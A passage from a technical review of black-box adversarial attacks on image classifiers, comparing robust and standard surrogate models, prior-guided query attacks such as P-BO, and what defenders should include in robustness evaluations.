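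A CIFAR-10 experiment gives a weaker test across architectures. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained three ResNet-18 models and used AutoAttack to make examples on them under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They tested these examples on DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 models trained with six kinds of adversarial training. On images that the target had classified correctly, robust accuracy stayed between 90.2% and 94.7%. The attack fooled DenseNet-121 on an average of 7.0% of these images and ViT-B/16 on an average of 8.2%.

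The transformer was no harder to fool than the convolutional network, but it was the weaker target. With full access to the baseline models, AutoAttack fooled ViT-B/16 on roughly 30% of images and DenseNet-121 on roughly 20%. Wei and colleagues didn't include a standard ResNet-18 as a source, so their results can't show that matching the training method helped.

### P-RGF and P-BO with robust surrogates

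Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested P-BO and several methods that, unlike the attacks in the ImageNet comparison, use a surrogate's gradient to bias random probes. The targets were three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. One was TRADES, a 2019 defence that also penalises changes in the model's predicted probabilities, and the others came from Rice and colleagues (2020) and Rebuffi and colleagues (2021). TRADES was the surrogate for the other two, and the Rice model was the surrogate for TRADES. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, with at most 1,000 queries per image.

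| Method | Rice target | TRADES target | Rebuffi target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (no surrogate) | 13.2% | 15.0% | 11.6% |
| RGF (no surrogate) | 9.3% | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| P-RGF | 23.4% | 22.8% | 19.1% |
| Bayesian optimization, no prior | 26.1% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| P-BO, λ = 1 | 36.2% | 32.2% | 25.9% |
| P-BO, adaptive λ | 36.2% | 33.9% | 27.2% |

The robust surrogate's gradient more than doubled RGF's success rate on every target. Successful attacks also took far fewer queries, with the median on the Rice target falling from 215 to 33. But P-RGF succeeded less often than Bayesian optimization without a surrogate, so a good prior didn't make up for the weaker search method.

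P-BO, which uses the surrogate's whole loss as a prior, had a success rate 5.5 to 10.1 points higher than Bayesian optimization without a prior, even with the prior's weight fixed at 1. On ImageNet, the same weight had made P-BO worse than using no prior. Adapting the weight did not change the success rate on the Rice target and added 1.7 and 1.3 points on the other two. These results suggest that the surrogate's loss was strongly correlated with the targets' losses, as the regret bound requires when the prior has full weight. However, Cheng and colleagues did not measure the correlation, and full weight had also worked between standard models on CIFAR-10. A robust ImageNet model might therefore not be a safe full-weight prior for another.

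Much of P-BO's advantage came almost immediately. The attack begins with ten random images, so the surrogate has no influence until query 11. On all three targets the median successful attack took 11 queries, so at least half the successes came by that query, when P-BO was doing little more than transferring an example from the surrogate. On the Rice target, these early successes account for at least 18% of all images.

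The experiment shows that a robust surrogate is a useful prior for a robust target. It doesn't compare robust and standard surrogates, because Cheng and colleagues assumed that a standard one would hardly help. The surrogate swaps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are better evidence for the effect of matching the surrogate's training to the target's.

### Slightly robust surrogates

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reported that a strongly robust surrogate is a poor guide to a standard target, but that a small amount of adversarial training can make a surrogate's targeted attacks transfer better than a standard surrogate's, even between convolutional networks and transformers.

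Zhang and colleagues proposed a trade-off as the explanation, since adversarial training made their surrogates smoother but less similar to standard targets. A smoother surrogate's gradient describes more of a long attack's path, so a little adversarial training can help if the surrogate becomes smoother before it loses most of its similarity to the target.

The toy classifier shows how similarity can fall slowly at first. Adversarial training reduces each input's weight in proportion to the training budget until the weight reaches zero. A budget of 0.005 halves the weights of the faint inputs, which average 0.01, and hardly changes the weight of the strong one. The table gives the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and each target's gradient. The robust target uses only the strong input.

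| Surrogate's training budget | Cosine with standard target | Cosine with robust target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.005 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 0.0075 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 or more | 0.30 | 1.00 |

A linear classifier has no curvature, so the table shows how adversarial training hurts a surrogate against a standard target but not how smoothness helps it. At a budget of 0.005, the harm is small enough for a modest benefit from smoothness to outweigh it. By 0.01, the surrogate has lost every faint feature that the standard target relies on, and smoothness can't restore them.

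In the toy example, more adversarial training of the surrogate always helps against a robust target. Djilani and colleagues used strongly robust surrogates, which is consistent with their gains on robust targets and losses on standard ones. They describe the robust surrogates used by Springer and colleagues as only slightly robust by current standards, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A surrogate of intermediate robustness might work tolerably on both kinds of target, but Djilani and colleagues didn't vary the training budget, so they didn't test this.

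### When the target's training is unknown

An evaluator testing a commercial classifier may not know whether the developer used adversarial training. Choosing the wrong surrogate lowers the attack's success either way. In the ImageNet comparison, using a robust surrogate instead of a standard one cut MI-FGSM's success on the standard ResNet-50 by a factor of about 3, while using a standard surrogate instead of a robust one cut its success on Swin-L by a factor of about 17. In percentage points, however, the drop on the ResNet-50 was four times the drop on Swin-L.

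Suya and colleagues tested all 31 combinations of their five CIFAR-10 local models, including ensembles that mixed standard and robust models, on a separate set of images. None transferred well to both the standard and the robust target.

| Local models | Transfer to standard target | Transfer to robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard | 65.6% | 9.4% |
| Two robust | 18.1% | 37.8% |
| All five | 63.5% | 9.5% |

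The mixed ensemble behaved almost exactly like the standard models alone. Suya and colleagues suggest that the attack concentrates on the standard models because they are easier to fool. This could happen through differences in gradient length. The attack maximises the sum of the models' losses, so it follows the sum of their gradients, and the longest gradients dominate. If the standard models' combined gradient is ten times as long as the robust models' and at right angles to it, the cosine between the sum and the robust part is 1/√101, or about 0.1. The value of a prior grows roughly with α², so the robust models' contribution is worth about 1% of what it would be on its own.

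Scaling the two parts to the same length before adding them would raise that cosine to 1/√2, or about 0.71. Against either kind of target, the mixture would then be worth half as many random queries as the matching surrogate. Suya and colleagues mention making the attack focus more on the robust models, but they didn't test it.

An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to merge the surrogates in advance. Like Prior-OPT, a score-based attack could measure the slopes along one standard and one robust gradient separately, then weight the two directions by those slopes, using one query per direction at each step. If the gradients are at right angles to each other, the combined direction recovers α₁² + α₂² of the target's squared gradient norm, so a useless surrogate wastes only the query used to measure its slope. In theory, this is the most promising use of a mixed set, but none of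 the experiments described here tried it with both kinds of surrogate.

A simpler approach is to use the first few images as a trial. Suya and colleagues suggest trying several ensembles and keeping the one that transfers best. At their transfer rates, a trial of 20 images per ensemble, or 40 queries in total, would yield about 8 successes for the robust ensemble and 2 for the standard one against the robust target. Against the standard target, it would yield about 4 for the robust ensemble and 13 for the standard one. On ImageNet at 4/255, the trial would need around 100 images per surrogate because even the better surrogate rarely succeeds against a robust target.

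Adapting the surrogate's weight reduces the harm from choosing the wrong surrogate. At full weight, a robust surrogate (TRADES) gave P-BO little or no benefit on standard CIFAR-10 targets. With an adaptive weight, it reduced the average number of queries on all three targets to between 59 and 66, compared with 81 to 93 without a surrogate. A standard surrogate would have reduced the averages to between 14 and 19.

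Suya and colleagues also tried to make the local models more like the target by retraining them on the images and labels that the query attacks produced. On MNIST, this increased direct transfer to a robust target from 3.4% to about 5%, and the local models became harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, transfer to the robust target barely changed, while transfer to the standard target fell from 65.6% to 40.7% with NES and to 19.7% with AutoZOOM. An evaluator can't rely on this method to turn a standard surrogate into a robust one.

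### What defenders should test

A developer who tests an adversarially trained model only with standard surrogates will overestimate its robustness. Against Swin-L, BASES succeeds on about 1 image in 80 with ten standard surrogates and 1 in 8 with two robust ones. AutoAttack succeeds on 1 in 4, and a stronger white-box attack might succeed on more.

Standard surrogates can also misrank defences. When Djilani and colleagues used standard surrogates, the mixture of a robust and a standard network looked weaker than Swin-L under all eleven attacks. With robust surrogates, eight of the eleven attacks succeeded less often against the mixture than against Swin-L. MI-FGSM, for example, had a success rate of 7.59% on the mixture and 8.94% on Swin-L. The results with standard surrogates had mostly reflected how closely the mixture's standard network resembled those surrogates.

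Developers can choose a harder test than most attackers can, because they know the training recipe and can use it to train a second model. But attackers can also obtain robust surrogates, since the weights of the leading defences are public. Djilani and colleagues examined the top 20 ImageNet defences on RobustBench and found that none of the developers had considered whether releasing their model would help attacks on other models. A useful black-box evaluation would therefore include published robust models of several architectures, along with a query attack such as Square that doesn't depend on choosing the right surrogate.
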